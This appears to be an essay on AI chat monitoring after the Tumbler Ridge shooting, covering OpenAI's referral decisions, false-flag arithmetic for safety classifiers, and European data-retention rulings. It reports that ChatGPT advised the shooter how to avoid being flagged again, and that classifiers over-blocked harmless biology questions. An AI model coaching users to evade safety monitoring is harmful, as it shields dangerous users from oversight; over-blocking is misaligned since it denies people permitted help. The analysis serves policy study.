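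Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on thirty complaints that people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed in September 2026. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations and policy team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had any part in the decision, and denied that public relations played a role. An amended complaint of 8 December, described in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice. No court has ruled on these claims.

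After the ban the shooter opened a second account. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Mark Follman, a Mother Jones editor who has seen large parts of her history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarised his findings for Canadian television. The shooter told ChatGPT what had happened to her first account, and it explained why her messages had been flagged and advised her on how to avoid another flag. The two accounts contained talk of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and graphic images she had uploaded. Her last exchanges, on 10 February 2026, were about the times of day when school shootings happen. After killing her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, she killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the school that afternoon.

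Mother Jones has a conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI has disputed the picture these exchanges give more than it has denied them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that in its motion to dismiss, the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

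OpenAI contacted the RCMP two days after the attack and passed on the second account once it was found. As of late September, the company had not answered Follman's question about whether its systems had ever flagged that account. OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who return, as O'Leary acknowledged in her 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister, but that system missed the second account.

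In the letter, OpenAI promised to keep revising its referral criteria with outside experts, set up a direct line to Canadian police, improve its detection of repeat offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. It also promised to teach its models to point distressed users to local help. The important change was to the referral criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it was already in place. Reviewers can now refer a user who poses a potential risk of imminent violence even if the user never mentions a target, a means or a time.

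### Which limit failed?

The clearest failure was in the threshold for referral, as OpenAI more or less conceded when it said it would now refer the June account. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The reviewers had seen enough to ban her, and enough for some staff to want the police involved. They disagreed about what the material meant and what the rules required.

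There is little evidence that a longer window would have helped. O'Leary wrote that the decision rested on "what we could see at that time", which might mean that the reviewers saw too little but could equally mean that they lacked hindsight. OpenAI has since told the court that more than 10,000 messages contain no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. If that is true, a reviewer who had read everything would still not have found a named target, the sort of evidence that would have met the old threshold. OpenAI has an obvious interest in stressing this, but outsiders should be able to check at least some of it, because on 3 December a federal judge in California refused to seal the chats wholesale and allowed only narrow redactions.

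However, the new criteria could make older conversations matter more than they did in June 2025. Reviewers looking for a target and a date can mostly stay with recent messages, but those who have to recognise danger without either will look for a growing fixation, which may take months of chats to see. So a company that lowers its threshold for calling the police also has a reason to read further back in the histories of many more people who turn out to be harmless.

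OpenAI also did not look widely enough, because it failed to connect the second account to the first. The company already knew who it had banned, and the new account reportedly contained her own description of the ban. Finding that account called only for a check on returning users after the flag, without reviewing anyone else's history. Once OpenAI had made the link, the recent ban for violent content would have been a strong reason to read the second account's conversations.

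Even with better linking, OpenAI's reviewers could not have read anything she may have typed elsewhere. OpenAI says that she complained about ChatGPT's newer updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

OpenAI may have had an easier opportunity to look back. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had begun refining its referral criteria with experts "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI could have checked which accounts it had already banned for violence now qualified for referral. That review would have been narrow, covering only people whom reviewers had already found to be breaking the rules. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's later policy mentions reopening closed cases when the criteria change.

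Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, defends the old threshold. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" and that "hindsight's hindsight". He worries more about a law that would force companies to report at a lower standard, and compares it to asking Google to monitor people's email. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues that AI companies should not be free to choose their own standard, because banks have to report suspicious transactions and health professionals have to report certain threats. OpenAI argues in court that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Geist is right that a single terrible case is a bad basis for setting a general threshold. But his comparison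 with email is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI was already monitoring these conversations, and its staff had already read them and only had to decide whether to pass on what they knew.

It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Mother Jones reports that the police had visited the attacker's home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs, and had at one point confiscated guns from the house and later returned them, though these were not the guns she used. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that the police have often responded badly to the reports they receive. However, the police knew about the hospital stay and the guns, which OpenAI could not have learned from her old chats, and they had never seen the months of violent fantasies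 that a reviewer could have read there.

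## How many innocent users does a flag expose?

Monitoring of the kind that caught the Tumbler Ridge account produces many false alarms, as the former FBI agent Michael German warned. The main reason is that almost nobody is planning an attack, so even a very accurate classifier will flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all accounts that are actually misusing the service.

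Two other numbers matter. The detection rate is the share of misusing accounts that the classifier flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags. Together with prevalence they give the precision of a flag, meaning the share of flagged accounts that are truly misusing the service:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-flag rate)

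A false-flag rate of 0.1% means that the classifier flags one harmless account in a thousand, not that one flag in a thousand is wrong. If there are enough harmless accounts, nearly every flag may be wrong.

### An invented example

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them (1 in 100,000) belong to people planning serious harm. A classifier that detects 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 900 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. About 0.9% of its flags would be correct, and it would flag about 111 innocent users for each attacker it detects.

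Suppose each flagged account holds 150 past conversations. If reviewers read all of them for every flag, they will read about 15 million conversations, more than 99% of them written by innocent people.

Now suppose that the reviewers start with only the flagged conversation, and that this clears 95% of the innocent accounts and wrongly clears 5% of the guilty ones. The reviewers miss 45 attackers, and about 5,000 innocent accounts and 855 guilty ones remain. About 15% of these are guilty, so the reviewers have a much better reason to read on. If they open the histories of these accounts, they will have opened about 1 million conversations in total, including the flagged ones.

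To catch the 45 extra attackers, each of whom might kill someone, reviewers would have to open the histories of 95,000 more innocent people, or about 2,100 for each extra attacker. This assumes that reviewers recognise every attacker whose history they read, which the Tumbler Ridge case gives little reason to believe. Reviewers may also get another chance to catch the 45 without opening those extra histories, since the classifier may flag them again next week over a conversation that is harder to explain. A judge would have to weigh the ratio of 2,100 to one at the balancing step of the proportionality test.

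### When would opening everything at once be justified?

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how many innocent people's histories reviewers would open for each extra case they caught by skipping the first look.

| Assumption changed | True flags | False flags | Precision | Innocent histories per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 2,100 |
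| The classifier detects every attacker | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 1,900 |
| False-flag rate of 0.01% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% | 210 |
| False-flag rate of 0.001% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 21 |
| 1 account in 1,000 is misusing the service | 90,000 | 100,000 | 47% | 21 |
| The first look wrongly clears half of the guilty | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 210 |

Improving detection barely lowers the number of innocent histories opened for each real case, but reducing false flags lowers it a lot. The two rows that end in 21 also call for different answers. Opening 21 innocent histories might be acceptable to stop one more mass shooting. But misuse as common as 1 account in 1,000 is more likely to be something like spam, and few people would let a stranger read 21 innocent histories to catch one more spammer.

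Full review is also easier to defend when the flagged conversation reveals very little, as when a hacking operation is split into harmless-looking jobs. If the first look cleared 95% of the guilty as well as 95% of the innocent, it would be useless as a filter, and 855 of the 900 attackers would get away. Opening every flagged user's history would then expose 111 innocent users for each extra attacker caught, which is the ratio of false flags to true ones. Urgency matters less, because reading a single conversation first takes only a few minutes.

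Hash matching is probably the closest real example of a flag that is seldom wrong. Software compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known child abuse images. This method accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made to the US clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. But a match already establishes what the user uploaded, so reviewers don't need years of chats to judge whether the flag was right.

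### What the published error rates measure

The most encouraging figure for a classifier on real traffic comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on a month of Claude traffic from December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, against 0.38% for an earlier version. Of every 10,000 queries, a first check on the model's internal activity passes about 550 to a stronger classifier, and 5 are refused. The first check takes little computing power and can be wrong often, because its mistakes only use more computing power.

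The 0.05% includes any genuine weapons requests, but these are probably so rare that nearly all the refusals are mistakes. The rate is per query, but reviewers open accounts. If mistakes fell at random, someone who sent 2,000 queries in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one refusal. But most people never ask about anything close to the subject, while a microbiology student may set off the classifier every week.

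Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 were much broader at its release in June 2026. Anthropic expected them to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and calls this the safety margin. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

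Anthropic at first set the margin in biology so wide that it blocked almost every biology query. In a small informal test, seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless exam questions. The classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, though the company expects some false positives to remain.

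A wide margin means knowingly flagging many innocent users. That is reasonable when a mistake only sends a question about mitosis to a less capable model, but a flag from such a system would be a poor reason to open someone's history. A company therefore needs a much stricter threshold for reviewing an account than for blocking a message. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds at which it escalates an account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concedes that enforcement against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and that the company's systems may flag valuable defensive work.

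The same document gives detection rates for OpenAI's monitor of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, on a test set of difficult cases. It gives no false-flag rate, so nobody can calculate the precision. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, of about 79% to 83% for a similar open model on two moderation test sets. But precision on a test set depends on the share of harmful examples in it. If a third of the examples were harmful, and precision and detection were both 80%, the false-flag rate would be 10%. If 1 account in 100,000 were misusing the service, the same classifier would have a precision below 0.01%.

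OpenAI reports that in tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. If one request in a thousand were malicious, the share of refusals that stopped a malicious request would have fallen from about 6% to under 2%, even though the newer safeguards stop more malicious requests. These figures cover refusals of single requests, not flags on accounts, but the trade-off is the same.

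Attacks spread over several messages are even harder to detect. *Conf-Guard* (2026) includes a test of Llama Guard 3, Meta's freely available classifier, which judged prompts without seeing the earlier conversation. On one dataset, it missed about 99% of attacks when set to refuse 1% of harmless requests, which is no better than chance. It still missed 65% when allowed to refuse 15% of harmless requests. The companies' own systems are surely better than this, but the 90% detection rate in the invented example may be too high for this kind of misuse.

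### The same people, again and again

Some innocent users are more likely to be flagged than others. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who says they recruit for cybersecurity firms complained that OpenAI banned them after they pasted in candidates' CVs, then rejected their appeal with a form letter. This is one person's unverified account, but a false flag is plausible because penetration testers' CVs are full of words that can trigger a cyber classifier, and a recruiter pastes in dozens of them.

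This clustering makes it less useful to wait for a second flag before opening a user's history. If errors were independent, requiring two flags would cut the 100,000 false flags in the invented example to about 100 while still flagging 810 of the 1,000 attackers. But the recruiter's second flag has the same cause as the first, so it adds almost no evidence. The same is true of a security tester's tenth question about networks.

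Businesses that build on OpenAI's API can add an optional identifier to each request for the person behind it. OpenAI can then act against that person alone, which reduces the risk to other people on a shared account.

### What appeals and enforcement figures leave out

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the 95% and 5% in the invented example are guesses about how often. OpenAI describes what its reviewers look for but doesn't give their error rate, and its page on content moderation doesn't give the number of flags, reviews, bans or successful appeals.

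Anthropic publishes more data. In the first half of 2026, users appealed against about 3.5% of its 11.4 million bans, and roughly one appeal in nine succeeded. If every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, about 0.4% of the bans were mistaken. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true figure is probably in between, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, while some innocent people switch to another company instead. The 11.4 million bans are about eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous half-year. Both totals cover every kind of breach, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from dangerous misuse.

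Even completely accurate appeals figures would miss most of the people whom flags expose, because a user who is cleared after a reviewer opens their history has no ban to appeal. This is true of nearly all of the 100,000 users in the hypothetical example.

To calculate how many innocent people a flag exposes, an outsider would need the false-flag rate per account and the reviewers' error rate, as well as the missing counts of how many histories were opened and how many of those turned up nothing. The companies must already know some of this, because they can count the flags their staff dismiss. It is harder for them to know how common misuse is, since they see only the misuse they catch. They could estimate it by checking a random sample of accounts, but if 1 in 100,000 users were misusing the service, they would have to check hundreds of thousands of people to find even a few.

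Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that engineers choosing between tools that detect child abuse images also typically can't find out how well each one performs. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card, which describes a model and its performance, for its own classifier of such images.

### Why a long history looks worse than a short one

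Reviewers who open an old conversation already know about the flag, so they read it more suspiciously. A joke from March about burning down the office means little until a classifier flags the same user for violence in November, when the joke starts to look like a missed warning. Fear of missing an attacker also makes reviewers more suspicious, because a miss can lead to a lawsuit, as it has for OpenAI.

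A longer history gives an anxious reviewer more chances to find something that looks bad. Suppose that each of an innocent person's conversations has a 1% chance of containing something that would alarm a suspicious reader. In 10 conversations, the chance of at least one alarming find is about 10%. In 150 it is 78%, and in 1,000 it is a near certainty. (Real conversations aren't independent. A horror writer will have hundreds of alarming ones and an accountant perhaps none, which is bad luck for the horror writer.)

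If 78% of innocent people have something alarming in their history, finding something alarming is very weak evidence of guilt. Even if every attacker had something too, the finding would raise the odds of guilt by a factor of only about 1.3. If 0.9% of flagged users are attackers, it would raise the probability that a flagged user is one to about 1.1%. A reviewer who has just read something disturbing will probably feel much surer than that.

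Old conversations can be very strong evidence, but only if reviewers know what specific evidence they are looking for before they start. Suppose that only one innocent user's history in 10,000 contains a plan to take a gun to a named school, and that half of all attackers' histories do. Finding such a plan would raise the probability of guilt from 0.9% to about 98%. To measure how much its reviewers read into ordinary lives, a company could mix the histories of consenting, unflagged volunteers into the review queue and count how many the reviewers call suspicious.

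## What have European courts said about storing everyone's data and searching it later?

There must be strong reasons to keep an archive if nearly everyone in it is innocent. Since 2010, European judges have tested such reasons in many cases about phone and internet records. Those records raise much the same problem as stored chats. The police want to look into a suspect's past, but nobody knows who the next suspect will be, so a law orders companies to keep records about everybody.

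Most of the cases concern traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. The laws in these cases required companies to store this data for the state. Whether the courts' limits also apply to an AI company that chooses to store chats is a separate question.

Two courts decided most of these cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including the UK. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on storing everyone's data before either of them did.

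### Six months in Germany

German law required telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic data for six months. Almost 35,000 people complained to the Constitutional Court, which declared the law void in March 2010 and ordered the companies to delete what they had collected.

The judges objected to the law because it had weak security rules, permitted too many uses, and was not open enough towards the people concerned, but they did not hold that storing everyone's data for six months is always unconstitutional. One reason they could tolerate such storage was that the records stayed scattered among many private companies, and the state had to take a further step to reach them. An AI company's archive lacks this separation, because the company that stores the chats also employs or hires the people who search them.

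### How the EU's own law fell

The German law implemented a 2006 EU directive passed after the bombings in Madrid and London. The directive made every member state require providers to keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. An Irish campaign group, an Austrian province and 11,130 other applicants in Austria challenged it. The CJEU declared the whole directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

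The directive passed the early steps of the proportionality test. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the judges accepted that stored records give the police extra chances to solve crimes, even though some criminals will communicate anonymously. But the directive failed the necessity test. It covered practically the entire European population, including people without even a remote link to serious crime, and made no exception for people whose communications are protected by professional secrecy. It let each state decide who could search the data and for which offences, and it required no independent approval. It set the same six-month minimum for every category of data, regardless of how long each was useful. It also let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the records.

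Under EU law, no aim, however important, can justify a measure that fails to respect the essence of a right. Courts apply this limit before they weigh the measure's aim against its intrusion on the right. The Data Retention Directive passed this part of the test because it did not allow anyone to learn the content of communications. A law that made AI companies keep everyone's chats for the police could not be defended this way, because chat archives consist almost entirely of content.

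Within a day of the ruling, the phone company Tele2 told Sweden's regulator that it would stop storing customers' data and erase what it had. The police complained within a week. Sweden's law, which stayed in force after the ruling struck down the directive, required companies to store data for six months. The British law of the time let ministers order storage for up to twelve months, and the politician Tom Watson was among those who challenged it. The CJEU decided the two disputes together in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016).

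The judges held that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate storage of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. They reasoned that storage had become the rule when EU law meant it to be the exception. They also found that traffic records, even without content, together reveal where people live, how they move and whom they know, and so allow a profile that is "no less sensitive" than the content itself.

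States could still order targeted storage, as long as they limited the categories of data, the people affected and the storage period to what was strictly necessary. The limits could be geographical, such as an area with a high risk of serious crime, but had to rest on objective evidence.

### Would a shorter period help?

A government that loses in court because it stored too much data for too long will naturally try storing less. The CJEU has considered this approach twice, once in relation to searching records and once in relation to keeping them.

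The case about searching concerned an Estonian woman, H. K., who received a two-year sentence for stealing goods worth between 3 and 40 euros and sums of cash up to 2,100 euros, using someone else's bank card, and acting violently towards people involved in court proceedings. Part of the evidence came from phone records, which Estonian companies had to keep for a year. The police had requested records for several periods, ranging from a single day in September 2015 to almost twelve months. Estonia's Supreme Court wondered whether a request covering a short period might be a minor enough intrusion to be justified for ordinary crime.

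The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 2 March 2021* (2021), usually known as *Prokuratuur* after the Estonian prosecutor's office, held that access to data that allows precise conclusions about someone's private life is a serious intrusion, however short the period it covers. Only serious crime or a serious threat to public security can justify it. Whoever approves a search has to decide before anyone has seen the data, so they can judge only how revealing that type of data tends to be. One day of location records might show only a commute, or it might show a visit to an abortion clinic.

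The length of the period still matters. The judges accepted that longer periods permit more conclusions about a person, and they required the authorities to limit the period in each case to what the investigation strictly needs. But keeping the period short does not by itself justify the search. The same reasoning applies more strongly to chats, since they usually reveal more than call records.

The Estonian case also established that a third party must approve a search. A public prosecutor had approved the requests, and Estonian law obliged prosecutors to act independently and to consider evidence in the suspect's favour. The judges found this insufficient because the same office directs the investigation and later argues the case in court. A later court review cannot make up for the missing independent approval, since by then the police have already read the records. A company's moderation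 team has a weaker claim to independence than the Estonian prosecutor, as it investigates the flag, decides how much history to open and then judges the user, usually without a legal duty to act independently.

Germany's second data storage law became the test case for shorter storage. It cut the periods to ten weeks for most traffic data and four weeks for location data, and left out email, the websites people visited and the content of messages. Companies had to encrypt the records and keep them apart from ordinary business data. Every access required two specially authorised people, and a log recorded who looked, when and why. It is hard to think of a more careful version of general storage. The law had been on hold since 2017, according to eucrim's *CJEU*.

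In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), the CJEU ruled against Germany's data retention law, which covered practically the whole population. The judges found that even four weeks of location data and ten weeks of other traffic data could reveal people's habits, homes and social circles. The exemption for confidential helplines and similar services applied to only 1,300 organisations, so companies still had to keep the records of lawyers, doctors and journalists.

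The CJEU also explained why the German law's careful access rules did not make it lawful. Keeping data and searching it are separate intrusions, so strict control of the searches does not justify the storage. Anthropic's 30-day rule has similar safeguards, including approved reviewers and an access log, and covers a period of almost the same length. By the CJEU's logic, these safeguards help justify searching the data but not keeping it. The comparison does not apply to chat histories that users choose to save, because nobody has to compel storage that a customer has asked for.

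### The unknown suspect

Governments object, with good reason, that targeted storage works when the police already know whom or where to watch, but the person they most need to trace may be a first-time offender nobody had noticed. If no one kept that person's records, a later order can't recover them. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), some states feared that the 2016 ruling had deprived them of a tool they considered necessary. In the SpaceNet case, the French government and several others argued that only general storage achieves the purpose efficiently.

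The CJEU has said that criminal investigations depend on all the available methods, not just one. It allows states to keep some kinds of data about everybody, such as subscribers' identities, and to require people to show official documents when they buy a prepaid SIM card. Targeted storage also does not require the authorities to know the suspects or the crime scene in advance. A state may order storage for airports, stations or districts with a high average rate of serious crime, and may then collect the records of everyone who passes through.

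States may also use a "quick freeze", which the CJEU described in its first *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in October 2020. Phone companies keep some data for purposes such as billing, and normally have to delete or anonymise it after a while. If a serious crime has happened or is reasonably suspected, the authorities can order a company to keep data it already has. The order must cover only data that may shed light on the crime, last for a set period, and be open to effective review by a court. It can extend to people who are not suspects, such as the victim's friends and colleagues. Marco Buschmann, Germany's justice minister in 2022, wanted quick freeze to replace general storage altogether, according to DW's *ECJ rules against mass data retention in Germany*.

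The alternatives do not fully answer the governments' argument. If a man with no record spent three months planning an attack from a quiet village, geographical targeting would probably miss him, and a freeze would preserve only the data his phone company still held for its own reasons when the police learned his name. The judges never showed that the alternatives would catch as many criminals. They decided that keeping everyone's records is too serious an intrusion even if it would catch more. That is a balancing judgement, although they describe it as a question of what is "strictly necessary".

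AI companies already do something like a quick freeze when they keep flagged chats longer than others. But in the judges' version, a public authority orders the freeze for a specified period on reasonable suspicion of a serious crime, and a court can review the order. Under Anthropic's policy, an automated flag is enough by itself, the two-year maximum is the same for every kind of flag, and no outsider reviews the decision.

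### Where the judges gave ground

In its 2020 ruling, the CJEU made a much larger concession, holding that a state facing a serious threat to its national security may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time. The threat must be genuine, and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body whose decisions are binding must be able to check that such a threat exists. The order must expire, but the state may renew it if the threat continues.

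Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation, published an analysis arguing that the judges implicitly overruled their earlier case law here. The exception's weak point is that a government can renew it each year. Because the threat of terrorism seldom ends on a particular date, general storage may in practice become close to the norm. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted in April 2021 that the country faced such a threat and let general storage continue, provided that the government regularly reassessed the danger.

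The CJEU has not extended the national security exception to ordinary policing. In SpaceNet, it rejected the European Commission's suggestion that particularly serious crime be treated like a threat to national security. Crime is a general and permanent risk, whereas the exception requires concrete circumstances that make a threat real at a particular time. An AI company that keeps everything because someone may be planning a murder is relying on a general risk. It would be closer to meeting the exception if it extended storage for two months because it had found an active espionage campaign.

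The 2020 judges also allowed general storage of the IP addresses people connect from, which providers can match to a subscriber's name. They allowed this only for fighting serious crime and preventing serious threats, because IP addresses can reveal everything a person does online. In April 2024 the court relaxed that limit too, in a case about the French anti-piracy authority, Hadopi. Copyright holders recorded the IP addresses of people who shared films and music illegally, and Hadopi asked internet providers for the names behind them so that it could send warnings. The offence was minor, and people who ignored the warnings risked a fine of up to 1,500 euros.

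In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the CJEU upheld such a system in principle. It held that general storage of IP addresses need not be a serious intrusion if the provider keeps the different categories of data strictly apart, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, a notice from Greece's copyright organisation (OPI), describes this requirement as "a genuinely watertight separation". If it is met, a state may use the addresses to fight crime in general.

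La Quadrature du Net, the French digital-rights group that brought the case, objected in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that authorities could now identify people for "petty purposes" and without a court's prior approval. The first complaint is fair, and eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* also describes the ruling as a partial departure from the earlier strictness. The second is somewhat overstated. The judges allowed Hadopi to send its early warnings without outside approval, but required a court or independent body to approve before it linked the same person to pirated files a third time, because by then the files' titles might reveal something about the person's private life.

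The ruling's graduated approach is probably its most useful part for chat review. Identifying the person behind an account is a small intrusion if the name stays separate from what they wrote, which strengthens the case for checking whether banned users have returned. The need for approval grows as searches reveal more about what the person is like.

### A phone as an archive

The CJEU case closest to opening someone's chats was about police access to a phone. In February 2021, Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel. Police seized the recipient's phone and tried to unlock it without approval from a court or prosecutor and without telling him. They failed, and he learned of the attempts only during later court proceedings. The offence carried at most a year in prison.

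In *Landeck* (October 2024), the CJEU held that even a failed police attempt to access the data on a phone falls under EU data protection law. It said full access can be a serious or even particularly serious intrusion, because messages, photographs and browsing history together may give a very detailed picture of the owner's life. The court did not restrict phone searches to serious crime, since that would leave the police unable to investigate many other offences properly. But national law must define which kinds of offence qualify, a court or independent body must approve the search beforehand except in justified emergencies, and the police must tell the owner the grounds for it once doing so can no longer harm the investigation.

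This looks more permissive than *Prokuratuur*, even though a phone reveals more than call records do. The difference may be partly because no law had required anyone to store the data on the phone. Its owner had kept the data for his own use, and the police wanted one suspect's device rather than part of an archive covering the whole country. A saved chat history partly resembles each situation, because the user may want it kept but the company holds it along with everybody else's.

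### Strasbourg's staircase

In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated surveillance as a process with stages. The case arose from Edward Snowden's disclosures that British intelligence agencies were collecting communications in bulk from internet cables. An agency first collects and briefly stores a mass of communications, software applies search terms to them, analysts examine the matches, and the agency keeps or shares the results. The court considered that the intrusion on privacy grows at each stage and is greatest once people are reading about an individual.

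The judges accepted that states may collect data in bulk to protect national security, but they required safeguards. An independent body must approve the operation at the start, the agency must consider at every stage whether it is necessary and proportionate, and independent supervisors must be able to review it afterwards. The British system failed because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not specify the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

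The stages closely match those of chat monitoring, from scan to flag to review to referral. The two courts disagree about how serious the first stage is. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Strasbourg court treated collecting the data as the mildest intrusion, whereas the Luxembourg court considers storing everyone's data a particularly serious intrusion even if nobody looks at it.

Later Strasbourg rulings have narrowed that gap. In *Ekimdzhiev* (2022), a Bulgarian lawyer and others challenged a law that made companies keep everyone's communications data for six months. The judges required much the same safeguards for storing and searching this data as for secret surveillance, and found Bulgaria's inadequate. The approval procedure did not ensure that the authorities searched records only when necessary, and there were no clear time limits for destroying data they had obtained for criminal cases.

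*Škoberne* (2024) went further. Slovenian courts had convicted a former judge of taking bribes, partly on phone data that companies had to keep for 14 months. A court had approved the police's access to the data, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation because Slovenia should not have required companies to store everyone's data. Although storage and access are separate questions, unlawful storage therefore makes even a properly approved search unlawful.

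Only one of these storage cases involved the content of everyone's messages. Russia required messaging services to keep the contents for six months and the communications data for a year, and to help the security service decrypt messages. In a terrorism investigation, the service demanded help decrypting messages from six Telegram accounts. Telegram said it could not comply without weakening encryption for all its users, and Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the matter to Strasbourg. In *Podchasov* (2024), the court found that the law impaired the very essence of the right to private life. It relied on the combination of storing everyone's messages, giving the security service direct access without adequate safeguards, and requiring decryption, so the case does not establish that storing content alone would be unlawful. It does suggest that storage is much harder for a state to defend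 when it includes content.

The table gives the storage periods in these cases.

| Ruling | What companies had to keep about everyone | For how long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Constitutional Court, 2010 | Traffic data | 6 months | Law void, but storage possible under stricter rules |
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 | Traffic and location data | 6 to 24 months | Directive invalid |
| *Tele2/Watson*, 2016 | Traffic and location data | 6 months in Sweden, up to 12 in the UK | General storage unlawful even against serious crime |
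| *Prokuratuur*, 2021 | Traffic and location data | 1 year | Searches only for serious crime, with independent approval |
| *Ekimdzhiev*, 2022 | Communications data | 6 months | Convention violated through weak safeguards |
| *SpaceNet*, 2022 | Traffic data; location data | 10 weeks; 4 weeks | General storage still unlawful |
| *Podchasov*, 2024 | Message contents; communications data | 6 months; 1 year | Convention violated |
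| *Škoberne*, 2024 | Phone data | 14 months | Convention violated by storage and search alike |

### Rules for a search

Although the courts disagree about storage, they largely agree on how an authority should behave before, during and after a search.

The CJEU held in 2016 that the police may generally search only the records of people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime. In special situations, such as terrorism, they may search other people's records if objective evidence shows that those records could help in the specific case. Under the same standard, a reviewer who wants to open accounts linked to a flagged one would need evidence about those accounts too.

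An automated flag only weakly connects a user to a suspected threat. In 2020 the CJEU allowed software to screen everyone's traffic data for signs of terrorism, but only during a serious threat to national security. The screening criteria must be specific and reliable, and they can't treat religion, political opinions or health as suspicious in themselves. Because such software makes mistakes, a person must re-examine each hit individually before the authorities take any measure against the user, and the court gave collecting more of that user's data as an example of such a measure. This rule comes very close to requiring staged review.

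The purpose of a search must also be serious enough and match the reason for storing the data. If a state keeps records to fight serious crime, the police can't search them over a minor offence, but the authorities may use them for the graver purpose of national security. On this principle, an AI company that justified 30 days of storage by citing cyberespionage could not properly search the archive for people who share passwords.

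An independent outside body must approve a search in advance, except in urgent cases, when it must review the search shortly afterwards. Under the same rule, a reviewer at an AI company who believed a shooting was an hour away could open the user's chat history at once, but would soon have to justify doing so to that body.

People should find out when an authority screens or examines their data, and the CJEU drew a sensible distinction between the two. When software screens everybody, the authority only has to publish general information about it. Once the authority identifies a person and examines their data more closely, it has to notify that person individually, as soon as doing so would no longer endanger its work. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general information by disclosing that they monitor conversations, but neither promises to tell users when a reviewer has investigated and cleared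 them.

The 2016 judges required that records be irreversibly destroyed when the storage period expires. Under Ekimdzhiev, authorities also need deadlines for destroying the copies they have taken for their own files. A company that deletes chats from its main servers on time could still fail the second requirement if extracts stay in an investigator's case notes for years.

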